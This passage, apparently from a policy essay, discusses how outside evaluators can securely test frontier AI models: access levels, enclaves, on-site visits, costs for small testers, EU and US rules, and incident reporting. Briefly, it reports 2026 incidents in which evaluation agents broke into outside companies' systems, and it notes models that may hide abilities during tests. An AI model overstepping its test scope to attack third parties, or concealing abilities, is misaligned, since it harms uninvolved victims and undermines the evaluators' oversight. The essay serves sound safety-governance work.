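| Black-box | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Short-lived keys, isolated machines, restricted records |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, and train the model further on chosen data | The model's size and design, and training data that defeats its safeguards | A controlled connection to the company's servers, and a log of every action |
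| White-box | Examine and change the model's internal activity, and train it in custom ways | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights | Work on the company's servers or premises, with vetted staff |
| Copy of the weights | Anything, with no way for the company to withdraw access | The whole model | Protection as strong as the company's own |

Deeper access can make a test more accurate. An evaluator who only asks questions may miss the one that brings out a dangerous ability. Grey-box access lets her train the model on examples of the task and see whether it was hiding the skill or lacked it. White-box access lets her look inside the model for behaviour that its answers never reveal.

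Charnock and colleagues also consider what an evaluator knows about the model, such as its training data, the company's own test results and its safety measures. A yes-or-no statement about whether internal tests agreed with the evaluator's findings reveals little. Full records of internal tests can show whether a model scored poorly because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed, but they may also contain dangerous biological details or unfixed weaknesses. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

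The access levels mostly rank the danger to the company's secrets rather than the danger to the public. Charnock and colleagues class a model with its filters switched off as black-box access, because the evaluator still only asks questions and reads answers. None of the summer's incidents required deeper access. An evaluator with the lowest level of access may therefore need the strongest sandbox, while one who studies a model's internal activity on the company's servers, without giving it any tools, may need little sandboxing.

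The time allowed for an evaluation also affects security. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Irregular often has two or three days. An evaluator with so little time has to choose between running more tests and checking the sandbox again. More time would leave keys valid for longer and take up more of the company's staff time, but both drawbacks seem manageable.

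### Testing a model without holding it

An evaluator can study a model closely without having a copy. She sends her analysis program to the AI company, which runs it on the model and returns the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. The company has to limit what it returns, because enough detailed results could let someone reconstruct part of the model.

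A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. An evaluator could put her private test questions inside and the company could add its model, without either seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models.

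Evaluators can also work at the company's offices. Other industries already use locked document rooms, escorts, staff vetting and accounts that expire automatically. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site testing the best format but not yet feasible. The outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 showed that short visits are possible, though OpenAI chose much of what they could examine.

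These methods keep the model away from the evaluator, but an agent that can run commands still needs a sandbox, wherever its weights are.

### Would strict requirements shut out small evaluators?

The case for strict security requirements is strong, because the people whose websites a model might attack have no say in how much risk an evaluator accepts.

But many security costs are about the same for an organisation of any size. Suppose meeting a standard costs £300,000 a year for staff, equipment and an audit. That is less than 0.5% of AISI's £66 million budget, but 15% of a small evaluator's £2 million budget. Small organisations might leave the field, and more of the work would then go to a few large suppliers like Irregular.

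AI companies also have an interest in who tests them. A company that expects an embarrassing result could refuse access on security grounds, and outsiders would find this hard to challenge because the security concern might be real. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that even AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. A university team has much less influence than AISI.

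So far, the summer's incidents don't seem to have had this effect at the two companies that disclosed the most about them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported in the autumn that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, although many people still questioned the field's independence. More evaluators would not solve that problem if the companies chose only those they found easy to work with.

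There are several ways to help small evaluators meet a high standard:

- **Company-provided environments** would save the evaluator from building a sandbox. But the company could see her tests and would control the records. Nor are its machines always safer, since the worst incident of 2026 began inside OpenAI's own research network.
- **A shared secure facility** could let many small teams book time on well-protected machines. One specialist staff could maintain it, and the companies under test wouldn't control the records. It would also be a single point of failure, so somebody independent would have to keep attacking it to find weaknesses.
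- **Public funding** could pay for a small evaluator's security without making it depend on the companies it tests. It can't buy access, though, if companies remain free to refuse.

A publicly funded shared facility looks like the best of these options for tests with reduced safeguards, which only a few teams need to run at once. Small evaluators could continue to test public models on their own machines under lighter rules. When a company refuses access on security grounds, it should have to name the missing protection, so that the evaluator can add it or ask an independent party whether it is necessary.

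Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national authorities accredit evaluators, which would take part of this decision away from the companies. In the United States, proposals to license evaluators had not become law by early December 2026. A licence goes further than accreditation because nobody could do the work without one. It could keep out careless testers, but also academics and newcomers who only want to test public models.

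Neither would guarantee safe tests. Almost any scheme would have approved AISI, whose agents still acted against real people. A licence would be more useful if it required checks before each dangerous test as well as an inspection every year or two.

### Which rules are binding?

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply to outside testers, but a company that gives a tester sensitive access would presumably have to consider the tester's security as part of protecting its model.

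The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. It is voluntary, according to a statement by its lead drafters in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the safety and security chapter to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels partly to fill this gap.

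Everything else is advice. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red teaming and agents, the work that caused the summer's incidents. It recommends careful sandboxing and turning off internet access where a test doesn't need it, but mainly to stop models from cheating. It doesn't rank its recommendations for evaluators with little money.

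For agents, the guide cites a draft of NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards agency, among other documents. The draft is guidance on how to run and report tests, not a security standard that evaluators have to meet. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published after the incidents are much closer to what evaluators need, but they are also voluntary.

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* is for the senior leaders who authorise and govern AI tests. That focus is useful because engineers can't decide alone whether a test is worth the risk. But following existing advice may not be enough. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, told Semafor in August that the field probably needed new best practices.

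An evaluator's most specific security duties therefore come from its contracts with AI companies. Ordinary laws on hacking, negligence and personal data also apply, but Martin noted that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered. It is unclear, for example, who should pay when a model breaks into a company that neither the developer nor the tester meant to attack. A contract can divide the cost between the developer and the tester, but it can't limit the rights of a victim who never signed it.

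### Reporting incidents

The summer's incidents called for fast, private warnings. Victims needed to know that someone had entered their systems, Irregular's customers needed to know about the open connection, and OpenAI needed to know what its model had done at AISI. Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated opposite ends of the same attack for days before they realised the two were connected.

Existing arrangements don't fit these needs well. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An intrusion that does no lasting damage might not qualify, even if it reveals a fault that affects several companies. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7, companies report on how they manage AI risks, but these reports can't replace urgent warnings. Governments updated the reporting framework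 in May 2026, and G7 talks touched on sharing incidents, but the leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The Paris Call of 9 November comes closer because it covers "AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm, so it could apply to a near-miss. However, its signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The call sets no deadline for warnings and doesn't require anyone to notify a victim. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

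Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Early coverage put the signatories at six countries and ten companies, but the Dutch government's list has nine of each, including the United Kingdom, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the declaration covers only two of the four AI companies involved in the Irregular incidents. Irregular isn't on the list either.

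A more useful rule would give evaluators and AI companies 24 hours to warn each other and any victim they can identify, even if they don't yet know the cause. The warning could be private, and a public report could follow once the victim has secured its systems. Under this rule, AISI would have told OpenAI by 29 July. The rule would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until a week after the breach ended.
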